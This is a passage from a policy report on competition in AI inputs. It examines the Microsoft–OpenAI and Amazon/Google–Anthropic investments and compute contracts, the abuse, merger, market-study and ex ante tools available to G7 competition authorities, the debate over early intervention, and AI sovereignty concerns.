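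- Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024: Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined market share were too small, so the CMA did not have to decide whether Amazon had influence.
- Google and Anthropic, November 2024: Google had not gained material influence.
- Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025: Microsoft had material influence but had not moved up to de facto control.

The OpenAI decision exposes a weakness in the British merger rules. Macfarlanes explains that the CMA thought Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and that only a move to a higher level of control would count as a new merger. In 2019 OpenAI had no chatbot and few people had heard of it. An investor can therefore gain influence over a developer that is too small to attract attention, and keep that influence without a review as the developer becomes one of the most important in the world.

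The CMA also took 15 months to reach a decision after asking for comments in December 2023, though the formal inquiry lasted only a day, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). In *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA took account of how the relationship had changed in the meantime. Microsoft had stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025, although it kept a right of first refusal on new capacity. According to Verdict's *CMA closes investigation into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, the CMA stressed that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

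### What has changed since then

The partnerships have become less exclusive and much larger.

| Partnership | Around January 2025 | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Right of first refusal on new capacity; exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | OpenAI can sell through any cloud; Microsoft's licence is non-exclusive |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion invested or promised | 14.6% of shares; at least $110 billion of spending |
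| Google and Anthropic | More than $2 billion invested or promised | 13.4% of shares; at least $121.3 billion of spending |

OpenAI loosened its ties to Microsoft in two steps. In late 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI said it would spend $250 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). In April 2026 the companies ended Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a capped share of its revenue until 2030. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and has a licence to its technology until 2032, according to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*.

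These changes suggest that a successful developer can negotiate its way out of an exclusive deal without help from an authority, though a weaker one might have had to accept the restriction. They also suggest that the exclusivity had drawbacks. Index.vn cites a memo in which Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, complained that the Microsoft partnership limited the company's reach among business customers.

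OpenAI has since accepted a narrower exclusive arrangement with Amazon, which became the only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI's Frontier platform for businesses. In February 2026 Amazon also promised OpenAI as much as $50 billion of new investment, while OpenAI committed another $100 billion to Amazon's cloud over eight years, on top of an earlier contract worth $38 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have now each invested in or agreed to finance the two leading independent developers.

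### Do the alleged harms fit Anthropic?

Anthropic is a good test case because it buys from several competing suppliers that also own part of it. It runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). It manages these chips as a single pool, so it can presumably move much of its work from one supplier to another.

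#### Steering Anthropic to one supplier

Anthropic's use of so many chips is strong evidence that no single investor has captured it. Anthropic has also given large contracts to smaller cloud companies, including one to Akamai worth $11.6 billion over seven years, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

The minimum payments could still steer Anthropic towards the three big cloud providers as a group. Sean calculates that they come to about $34 billion a year if spread evenly. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, or about $39 billion a year. At that rate, the minimums would take up almost nine-tenths of this spending. If the spending doubled, they would take up 43%.

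Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon and Google matter most if the company grows more slowly than it expects. It would then have spare capacity that it had to pay for anyway, and another supplier could hardly offer a price low enough to win the work. SpaceXAI would be an obvious place to cut spending, because Anthropic can cancel its contracts there. Competition authorities should therefore examine minimum payments as carefully as formal exclusivity.

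#### Access to confidential information

A supplier can learn about a developer's plans from its orders, and may learn more by financing the developer. Google has offered Anthropic further funding that depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, so Google presumably needs regular revenue figures from a company whose models compete with its own. Access to those figures matters less now that Anthropic has to publish its results, but technical information, such as a new model's chip requirements, remains sensitive.

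A developer that uses several suppliers limits how much each one learns about its business, but it could pass one supplier's secrets to another, even by accident. Anthropic, for example, knows the prices and plans of Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. In the contracts it published, Anthropic blacked out the price of Broadcom's chips and the targets tied to Google's and Amazon's funding. These redactions are frustrating for outsiders but good for competition, because suppliers that can see each other's prices have less reason to undercut them. An authority could ask who at each company sees confidential information and whether those people also work on competing products.

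#### Softer competition between partners

Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, which gives it a reason to compete less hard against Claude, but probably not a strong one. Suppose a better offer would win Gemini 100 customers, 30 of them from Claude, and each customer brings a profit of 10 to the company that serves it. Google would gain 1,000 from Gemini and bear about 40 of the 300 that Anthropic would lose. The stake would reduce Google's gain by only 4%, so Google would still make the offer unless the offer was barely profitable.

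The supply contract could have a greater effect than the shareholding. If Google also earned 3 on the computing power and sales fees for each Claude customer, it would lose another 90, more than twice what it loses as a shareholder. An authority that looked only at the shareholding would therefore miss most of Google's loss. A minimum payment would reduce the loss, because Anthropic might still have to pay Google for some computing power after the customers left.

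The smaller stakes are very unlikely to have this effect. Nvidia owns 0.9% of Anthropic, far too little to make it compete less with AMD for Anthropic's orders. Amazon, however, is a large shareholder in Anthropic and also supplies its competitors. It therefore has a good reason to treat Anthropic well, and a reason to treat an independent start-up worse if the start-up takes customers from Claude. The start-ups that rent from Amazon would know better than Anthropic whether this happens.

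#### Finance and assured capacity

The investments also benefited competition, since Amazon and Google helped finance Anthropic, which now competes with both of them. It is hard to know whether Anthropic could have raised as much elsewhere in 2023, when its revenue was small and training was already expensive. It has other sources of money today, so its need for funding is a weaker defence of the 2026 deals than of the early ones. The early funding was also expensive, since Amazon's $6.2 billion of loans became a claim worth about 25 times as much.

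Guaranteed computing capacity matters even to a rich developer. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic bought about $5 billion of short-term computing power in the third quarter. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous one. Anthropic might have avoided the loss if it had secured more capacity under long-term contracts.

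In a statement published by its investor GIC, Anthropic said it had signed agreements for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom. Together these equal about a tenth of the 97 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that JLL expects the world to add. While memory and grid connections are scarce, these agreements could make smaller developers wait longer for capacity, whether or not the suppliers own shares in Anthropic.

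## What the G7 authorities can do, and where they disagree

A small developer that waits a year for computing power because Anthropic ordered first has a serious problem but usually no grounds for a legal complaint. Competition authorities can act only within their statutes, which differ considerably across the G7. The EU, Britain, Germany and Japan have added special rules for large digital companies to their ordinary competition law, while the United States and Canada have not.

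| Tool | What triggers it | How long it takes | What it can order | Main gap for AI inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abuse case | Signs that a dominant company is breaking the law | Often several years, plus appeals | Fines, changes in conduct, rarely a break-up | Shortages without unlawful conduct |
| Merger control | A deal above a threshold, or one the authority calls in | Five weeks to eight months in the EU | A ban or conditions | Supply contracts and internal growth |
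| Market study | Usually the authority's own decision | A few months to two years | Usually nothing; remedies in Britain, Germany and Italy | Factories and suppliers abroad |
| Ex ante rules | Designation of a large company | About a year, plus time to comply | Lasting duties towards users and competitors | Chips, memory, energy and talent |

### Abuse cases

Authorities can bring an abuse case over almost any input, because a chipmaker, a cloud provider and an electricity producer can all be dominant. The usual problem is that these cases are slow. The European Commission opened its case about Google's treatment of rival shopping services in November 2010, fined the company €2.42 billion in June 2017 and won the last appeal in September 2024. At that pace, an AI case opened when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would reach a decision in mid-2029.

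Some authorities are faster. In April 2025, the Japanese authority ordered Google to stop imposing restrictive terms on its business partners, according to the compendium that the G7 competition authorities updated for that year's Ottawa summit. The authority had announced its investigation 18 months earlier.

An authority can also issue an interim order while it investigates. In April 2020, about five months after press publishers complained, the Autorité ordered Google to negotiate with them over payment. It fined Google €500 million in 2021 for failing to comply. In 2023 it ordered Meta to set objective and non-discriminatory criteria for choosing partners that check online advertisements. A similar order could require a dominant chip supplier to use clear criteria to decide which customers to serve first. The authority would need evidence of a probable infringement and urgent harm, and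 long waiting times for chips would not be enough on their own to show either.

Abuse-of-dominance law is poorly suited to high-bandwidth memory. Only three companies make it, and each may face too much competition from the other two to be dominant. All three could charge high prices without breaking the law, as long as they did not coordinate.

Italy has a rule that can apply to companies that are not dominant. Since 2022 its law has presumed that a business depends on a digital platform if the platform is a key gateway to users or suppliers, though the platform can try to rebut this. The Italian authority first used the rule against Meta in a dispute over music licences, which ended with commitments in May 2025. The rule might help a model developer that relies on one cloud marketplace for its sales. It would be less useful to a company buying chips, because a chipmaker is not an intermediary.

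### Merger control and call-in powers

Merger control has firm deadlines. The European Commission has 25 to 35 working days for a first review and another 90 to 125 if it has serious doubts, although informal talks beforehand can add months. Merger control can cover any input if ownership or control changes, which is why the acqui-hires and partnerships caused so much argument about what counts as a merger.

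Call-in powers let authorities review purchases of small companies whose turnover is too low for compulsory notification. Italy's power, which also dates from 2022, allows its authority to demand notification up to six months after a deal. The authority must see an apparent risk to competition, and the companies must either meet one of the two ordinary thresholds or have a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion. Any purchase by Nvidia, Google or Microsoft would meet the €5 billion test. Italy examined seven deals below its thresholds in 2024, and Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai reached the European Commission through the Italian call-in power.

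Support for call-in powers has grown since the Court of Justice's Illumina ruling, which ended referrals like those seven countries had made over Inflection. CMS's *The European Competition Network (ECN) supports merger control "call-in" mechanisms* links that ruling to a joint statement by the EU's 27 national authorities and the Commission's competition department. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Joint Statement by the European Competition Network (ECN)* (2026) calls for authorities to use these powers as a targeted tool, case by case. The Autorité consulted on a French call-in power in January 2025 and found that a targeted power was the most popular option.

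Companies object that they cannot be sure a deal is safe if an authority may call it in afterwards. A short time limit reduces this uncertainty but gives authorities less time to discover a harmful deal. Italy's six-month limit seems a fair compromise for an ordinary acquisition. It may be too long for an acqui-hire, because the team could have spent those months working on the buyer's products.

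Britain changed its thresholds instead. Since January 2025, the CMA has been able to review a deal if one company has at least a 33% share of a British market and more than £350 million of British turnover, and the other has a link to the UK. The two need not be competitors. Under this test, the CMA could probably have examined whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, a question it did not have to decide in 2024.

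Merger thresholds do not help authorities review an arrangement that is not a merger. Anthropic's promise to spend $110 billion with Amazon is a supply contract, and Amazon's non-voting shares give it far less than the decisive influence that EU merger law requires. An authority concerned about the minimum payments would need to bring a case under the rules on abuse of dominance or restrictive agreements.

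### Market studies that end in orders

A market study can cover every AI input, including energy and talent, which other tools barely reach. In most countries, the authority can only recommend changes after the study. In Britain, Germany and Italy, it can also impose remedies on companies that have broken no law.

Britain has the longest experience with such powers. In 2009 an inquiry into airports ended with an order for their owner, BAA, to sell three of them, including Gatwick. The German and Italian powers date from 2023. Italy's first study under its powers concerned airline pricing algorithms, and the authority expected it to take about two years.

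In principle, this is the best tool for a concentrated industry in which nobody has misbehaved, such as memory, because an authority would not have to prove a cartel or an abuse. But most memory factories are in Asia, and the Italian authority could hardly make Samsung build another one in South Korea. It could do more about the terms cloud providers offer Italian customers.

### Ex ante rules

The four ex ante regimes in the G7 choose their targets differently, and this largely determines which inputs they can reach.

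| Regime | Companies covered | AI inputs within reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Gatekeepers in ten listed kinds of service | Cloud services, search data |
| UK digital markets regime | Large companies with entrenched power in a particular digital activity | Search data, possibly cloud services |
| German rules for large platforms | Alphabet (Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft | Potentially any input those five companies control |
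| Japanese smartphone law | Apple and Google | Almost none; it mainly opens up distribution |

The Digital Markets Act applies the same basic duties to every gatekeeper. It covers operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but does not list foundation models or chips. The Commission took almost 13 months to designate the Amazon and Microsoft cloud services, and the companies then have six months to comply, about 19 months in total. That is much shorter than a typical abuse case but still a long time in AI. A gatekeeper that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, or up to 20% for repeated infringements.

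The British regime is more flexible. The CMA normally has nine months to decide whether a company has strategic market status, and then writes rules for that company. This allowed it to give publishers a specific choice about Google's use of their content for AI. The flexibility makes outcomes harder to predict, because the CMA can decide not to start an investigation, as it did for cloud services. The law covers digital activities, so selling chips probably falls outside it.

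Germany's rules cover the widest range of each company's business. The Bundeskartellamt first designates a company as having "paramount significance for competition across markets", whether or not it has done anything wrong, and can then prohibit particular practices. It designated Microsoft in September 2024, citing its leading role in cloud services and AI and the dominance of Windows. Because the designation covers the whole company, the authority could examine a new AI product without making a new designation.

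Appeals go straight to Germany's highest civil court, which upheld Amazon's designation 21 months after the authority announced it. The authority has not designated Nvidia. To be designated, a company must be significantly active on multi-sided or network markets, and it is unclear whether CUDA's community of programmers would meet this requirement.

Japan's law took full effect in December 2025 and covers smartphone operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines. It may help AI developers reach phone users, but it will not help them get chips.

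### How the American and Canadian powers differ

American agencies have to persuade a judge more often than European ones do. The Department of Justice brings its monopoly cases in court, while the FTC can either do the same or use an internal procedure whose decisions can be appealed. The department sued Google over search in October 2020, won a ruling in August 2024 and got an order on remedies in September 2025. The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he ordered it to share some search data with competitors and banned exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine and its Gemini assistant. An American court can therefore impose duties similar to those in the Digital Markets Act, but only after years of litigation about one company's conduct.

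The agencies have more freedom with mergers. They can challenge a deal of any size, even after it has closed, so they do not need a separate call-in power. Congress has not passed ex ante rules for digital platforms. The best-known bill, which would have restricted self-preferencing, did not reach a vote in the full Senate or House in 2022.

Like the US authorities, Canada's Competition Bureau has to take contested cases to another body, in its case the Competition Tribunal. It did so in November 2024 in a case about Google's advertising technology. Parliament changed the law in 2023 and 2024 to give the Bureau formal powers to conduct market studies and to let the Tribunal prohibit a dominant company's conduct on the basis of either its intent or its effect.

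Canada also abolished its efficiencies defence, which allowed a merger that harmed competition if the savings were large enough. The European Commission, by contrast, has promised to consider efficiencies in more detail in its own reviews. The difference is smaller than it looks, because EU law counts savings only if customers benefit from them, while the old Canadian defence could protect a merger that raised prices.

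### The argument for acting early

In the 2025 compendium, all the G7 authorities accepted that enforcement had to be timely and flexible. They disagree about whether to impose duties before anyone has broken the law, and whether to block a deal because of what might happen later. The argument for doing either has three premises.

1. AI markets tend to tip towards one company or a few.
2. A market that has tipped is very hard to open again.
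3. Authorities can recognise the danger while there is still time to act.

The evidence for tipping varies widely by input. It is strong in search and reasonably strong in chip software, where programmers and customers both concentrate on CUDA. It seems weaker for chatbots, since ChatGPT has lost share to two competitors. The first premise is therefore too broad, though it may hold for some of the inputs that chatbots need.

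Search is also the best evidence that tipping lasts. Google handled about 80% of American queries in 2009 and nearly 90% in 2020, even though Microsoft spent heavily on Bing throughout. Litigation came too late to prevent Google's dominance and may not undo it.

The third premise is the weakest. When Facebook bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, the British and American authorities both allowed the deal. The British authority thought Instagram was unlikely to become a strong competitor for advertising. The FTC later sued to undo the deal, but a court rejected its case in November 2025, partly because Facebook's parent company now faced competition from TikTok and YouTube. Supporters of early action can say that the authorities missed their chance to stop the deal in 2012, while sceptics can reply that the authorities misjudged the market twice and that a new competitor arrived anyway.

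European enforcers tend to present early action as a way of protecting newcomers. Benoît Cœuré, the Autorité's president, said in Bonn on 20 November 2026 that authorities had a duty to understand changing markets so that their intervention could help new companies to emerge and grow (Autorité de la concurrence, *10ème Journée franco-allemande de la concurrence*, 2026). Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, has described the purpose of merger control as protecting competitive markets "without allowing an accumulation of power that can be abused" (quoted in Cleary Gottlieb, 2026), which implies that authorities should be able to act before any abuse occurs.

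### The case for waiting

American officials often begin with the harm that regulation could do. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". In its AI plan of July 2025, the administration told the FTC to review investigations begun under President Biden, to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, has argued against rushing to regulate AI, partly because he thinks regulation could entrench the largest companies. He also said the FTC must stop those companies from weakening competition from AI start-ups by controlling them.

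This is an argument against new rules more than against enforcement. The Department of Justice is investigating Nvidia, and the FTC is looking closely at acqui-hires. Washington and Brussels disagree much more about the Digital Markets Act, one of the foreign rules the White House said in February 2025 it would scrutinise for their effect on American companies.

Frank Easterbrook, an American legal scholar and later a judge, gave the classic argument for caution in 1984. He argued that if a court wrongly allows a monopoly, high prices will eventually attract competitors, whereas if it wrongly bans a useful practice, customers lose the benefits for as long as the ruling stands. The claim about competitors is weaker in a market with strong network effects, where a newcomer may fail despite high prices and a good product.

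One reason for authorities to wait before acting is that new developers are entering the market for AI models quickly. The OECD's count of language-model developers grew fivefold in little more than two years. Another reason is that forecasts can fail, as when many people feared that Microsoft's exclusive rights would tie OpenAI to it for years, but the companies loosened those rights themselves. Neither fact is much evidence about chips or memory, where entry is far slower.

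Businesses also say that rules deter investment and delay products. BIAC has asked authorities to intervene only when they have substantive evidence of specific harm. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act when it postponed its AI features in the EU in 2024. Apple chose to delay and had an interest in making the law look harmful, but iPhone users in the EU did wait about five months longer than Americans for the features.

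European companies make a related argument about size. Seven companies, including Airbus, Mistral and Siemens, wrote in European Tech Creators' *Europe’s Tech Creators' Wake-Up Call* that Europe was "losing global competitiveness each and every day". The same seven formed a permanent lobby group to press for easier mergers and faster deregulation, according to The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group*. Giving them room to grow could produce stronger competitors to American companies or simply reduce competition within Europe.

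Whether to act early depends as much on how much harm a later abuse case could repair as on how likely the market is to tip. Suppose a tipped market would cost customers 100. Early rules would prevent 80 of that loss, while a later abuse case would recover 30. If the market tips, acting early is therefore worth 50 more than waiting. If the rules cost 10 in lost investment whether or not the market tips, they are worthwhile when the chance of tipping is above 20%. If a later case could recover 60, acting early would add only 20, and the chance of tipping would have to exceed 50%.

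This favours acting early on deals that move a whole technical team, because an authority can hardly undo them. It also favours modest measures that do little damage if the forecast is wrong, such as making it easier to switch cloud provider. The case for detailed rules on foundation models is much weaker while new developers keep appearing and the leaders keep changing.

### Sovereignty and the June 2026 suspension

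Governments also worry about technological sovereignty, which European and Canadian leaders use to mean secure access to the technology a country needs. This concern has little to do with market power. A market for AI inputs can have many competing suppliers and still be insecure if all of them are subject to the same foreign government.

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a US government order that cited an unspecified national security concern. The order covered non-Americans both inside the United States and abroad, and Chan reported that it forced Anthropic to suspend access for all customers, including Americans. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said the episode showed that Europe and Canada could be "in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lost access to advanced models.

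More competition among American developers would not have removed that vulnerability, because the government could just as easily have given the same order to ten companies.

| Who supplies leading models to Europe | Can customers choose? | Could one foreign government cut off the supply? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One American developer | No | Yes |
| Ten American developers | Yes | Yes |
| One European developer | No | Only through its chips, cloud services or other foreign inputs |
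| Developers in several countries | Yes | Probably not all of it |

A European monopoly would make access more secure but leave customers with no alternative if it raised prices. Having suppliers in several countries would reduce both the risk of losing access and the risk of higher prices. Easy switching would also help with both, because a customer that can move its software in a day loses less when one model disappears. Open-weight models also offer protection, since no government can withdraw a copy that a company already runs on its own machines. But the best ones are Chinese, so a company that relied on them for future improvements would depend on another foreign country.

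Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that countries needed to "build out and diversify". Days earlier, on 4 June, his government had published an AI strategy that included public investment in infrastructure and more cooperation with allies. The European Commission had presented its Tech Sovereignty package on 3 June. *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift* (Scott, 2026) reports that the package included proposals to increase EU-owned chip manufacturing and cloud infrastructure, and a commitment to open-source technology. Both plans came before the suspension, which strengthened the case for them.

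France and the Netherlands want the package to do more. In a joint text published by the Government of the Netherlands (2026), they called for measures that create predictable European demand and reward companies for creating value in the single market. They also wanted more European action to develop frontier AI models and secure access to them. Predictable demand could help a European cloud provider finance its first large data centre. But if public buyers could choose only among two or three European suppliers, they might pay more for a worse service. Competition authorities could help governments design tenders that stay open to newcomers.

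The French presidency published two documents on 2 December, in the week of the G7 summit in Paris. Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026) presents industrial projects as evidence of both the opportunity and the challenge, and sets out conditions for success. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) announces a public-private venture for sovereign AI research. Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reported that Mistral, Airbus, BMW and others had promised to speed up AI projects that might yield up to €150 billion a year.

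These initiatives could increase competition by adding suppliers, but they could also lead companies to coordinate when they should compete. Authorities can police this distinction more easily when the partners do different things, such as an aircraft maker and a model developer, than when several cloud providers plan their capacity together.

### Should merger control serve other public aims?

The sovereignty debate extended to merger control three days after the Paris summit, when the European Commission adopted new guidelines on 7 December for assessing mergers notified from 1 January 2027. The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) explains that they replace the guidelines of 2004 and 2008, including those that set out the ability and incentive test for foreclosure. The new guidelines cover killer acquisitions for the first time,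 introduce an "Innovation Shield" for some mergers that the Commission considers unproblematic, and describe when a merger that makes a company larger may help competition.

In covering the same text, The Brussels Times led with killer acquisitions, while Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026) emphasised size. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said it was creating the conditions for European companies to become world champions. Ribera warned that the reform was not a "blank cheque" for oligopolies or monopolies, according to El Español's *Bruselas relaja el control de fusiones para crear 'campeones europeos'* (2026).

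The practical change may be smaller than either emphasis suggests. When the Commission published its draft in April, *EU overhauls merger rules amid calls for European champions* (Foo, 2026) reported that hopes of easier approval for such champions were unlikely to be met. A legal briefing by Mondaq (2026) described the draft as mostly organising existing practice, although the draft also contained a new framework for labour markets, which could matter for acqui-hires. The Commission has approved more than 99% of past mergers, so merger control can hardly be the main reason Europe has few large AI companies.

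EU governments do not agree on the aim either. Table.Media's *European Champions* (2026) reported in February that six member states had defended the existing competition rules, while some larger ones hoped to change them. Small countries have good reason to be wary, because a French or German champion may charge their citizens more without employing many of them.

According to the European Commission's *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines* (2026), resilience and sustainability have become relevant to competition itself. This is easy to accept when customers value reliable supply. For example, customers of two memory suppliers would benefit if a merger let the suppliers keep delivering after an earthquake. It is harder to accept when a merger raises prices for today's customers to make the whole country less dependent on foreign technology, because no market analysis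 can show how much extra people should pay for that.

Cœuré addressed this problem in Bonn, saying merger control was under pressure "from all sides" to consider aims such as competitiveness, economic sovereignty and resilience. He accepted that authorities needed to examine what role these aims could play, but did not want people to expect the authorities to settle trade-offs that "only elected politicians can decide on".

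France and Germany already have a procedure for such trade-offs. The German economics minister can approve a merger that the Bundeskartellamt has blocked if the benefits to the economy or the public interest outweigh the harm to competition. The French economy minister can also override the Autorité on grounds such as industrial development or employment. Ministers have rarely used these powers. This seems better than asking an authority to weigh sovereignty inside its competition analysis, because the public can see how the merger will harm competition and who decided to accept that harm. The EU has no equivalent power to approve a blocked merger, which helps explain the pressure on the Commission's guidelines.

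### What cooperation can achieve without a common law

The authorities can exchange methods, market knowledge and warnings without a shared statute. For example, a technical explanation of how CUDA affects switching is as useful to the Canadian authority as to the French one. They can also time their inquiries so that a company does not give one authority an account that another could disprove. Japan's authority exchanged information with foreign counterparts during its Google case, even though each was applying its own law.

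Confidential documents are harder to share, since an authority often needs the company's permission. Companies tend to give it in merger reviews, where they want a quick decision and compatible remedies. They have less reason to help two authorities build abuse cases against them.

Cœuré cited the cases about Apple's rules on tracking by apps as a good example of Franco-German cooperation. France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, while Germany was pursuing its own case about the same rules. But both countries apply EU competition law, which makes cooperation easier than it would be with the United States or Japan.

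A remedy can also spread to other countries without a formal agreement. In April 2025 Germany's Bundeskartellamt made Google's commitments to change its licences for software in cars legally binding, and these commitments apply across Europe. A chipmaker or cloud provider might likewise find it cheaper to change its contracts everywhere than to keep a separate version for each country, though it has less reason to do so if the old terms are very profitable.

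Authorities that cooperate can still reach different decisions. In 2023 the CMA blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, while the European Commission approved it with conditions and an American court refused to stop it. The CMA accepted a revised deal later that year. In July 2024 the CMA, the Commission and the two American agencies said in a joint statement on competition in AI that each would still make its own decisions.

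### The American presidency of 2027

The United States takes over the G7 presidency on 1 January 2027, so it will largely decide whether the competition meetings continue. The Autorité de la concurrence did not mention a next meeting in its notice about the Paris summit. There was no competition meeting in 2020, when the United States last held the presidency, but that is weak evidence of what it will do in 2027, because the pandemic also prevented the leaders from holding their planned summit.

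A meeting on how to depend less on American suppliers, or on extending ex ante rules, would fit badly with American policy. Scott reported in June that Washington opposed multilateral agreements that might weaken the country's industrial advantage. It was also promoting exports of an "American AI technology stack", meaning hardware and software sold to other countries as a package, often with help from public finance.

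Acqui-hires would be an easier subject, because the FTC and several European authorities are concerned about them and can act under existing merger law. The authorities could also compare evidence on chip supply, since France and the United States are investigating Nvidia. Either topic would let an American host discuss AI inputs without endorsing the Digital Markets Act.
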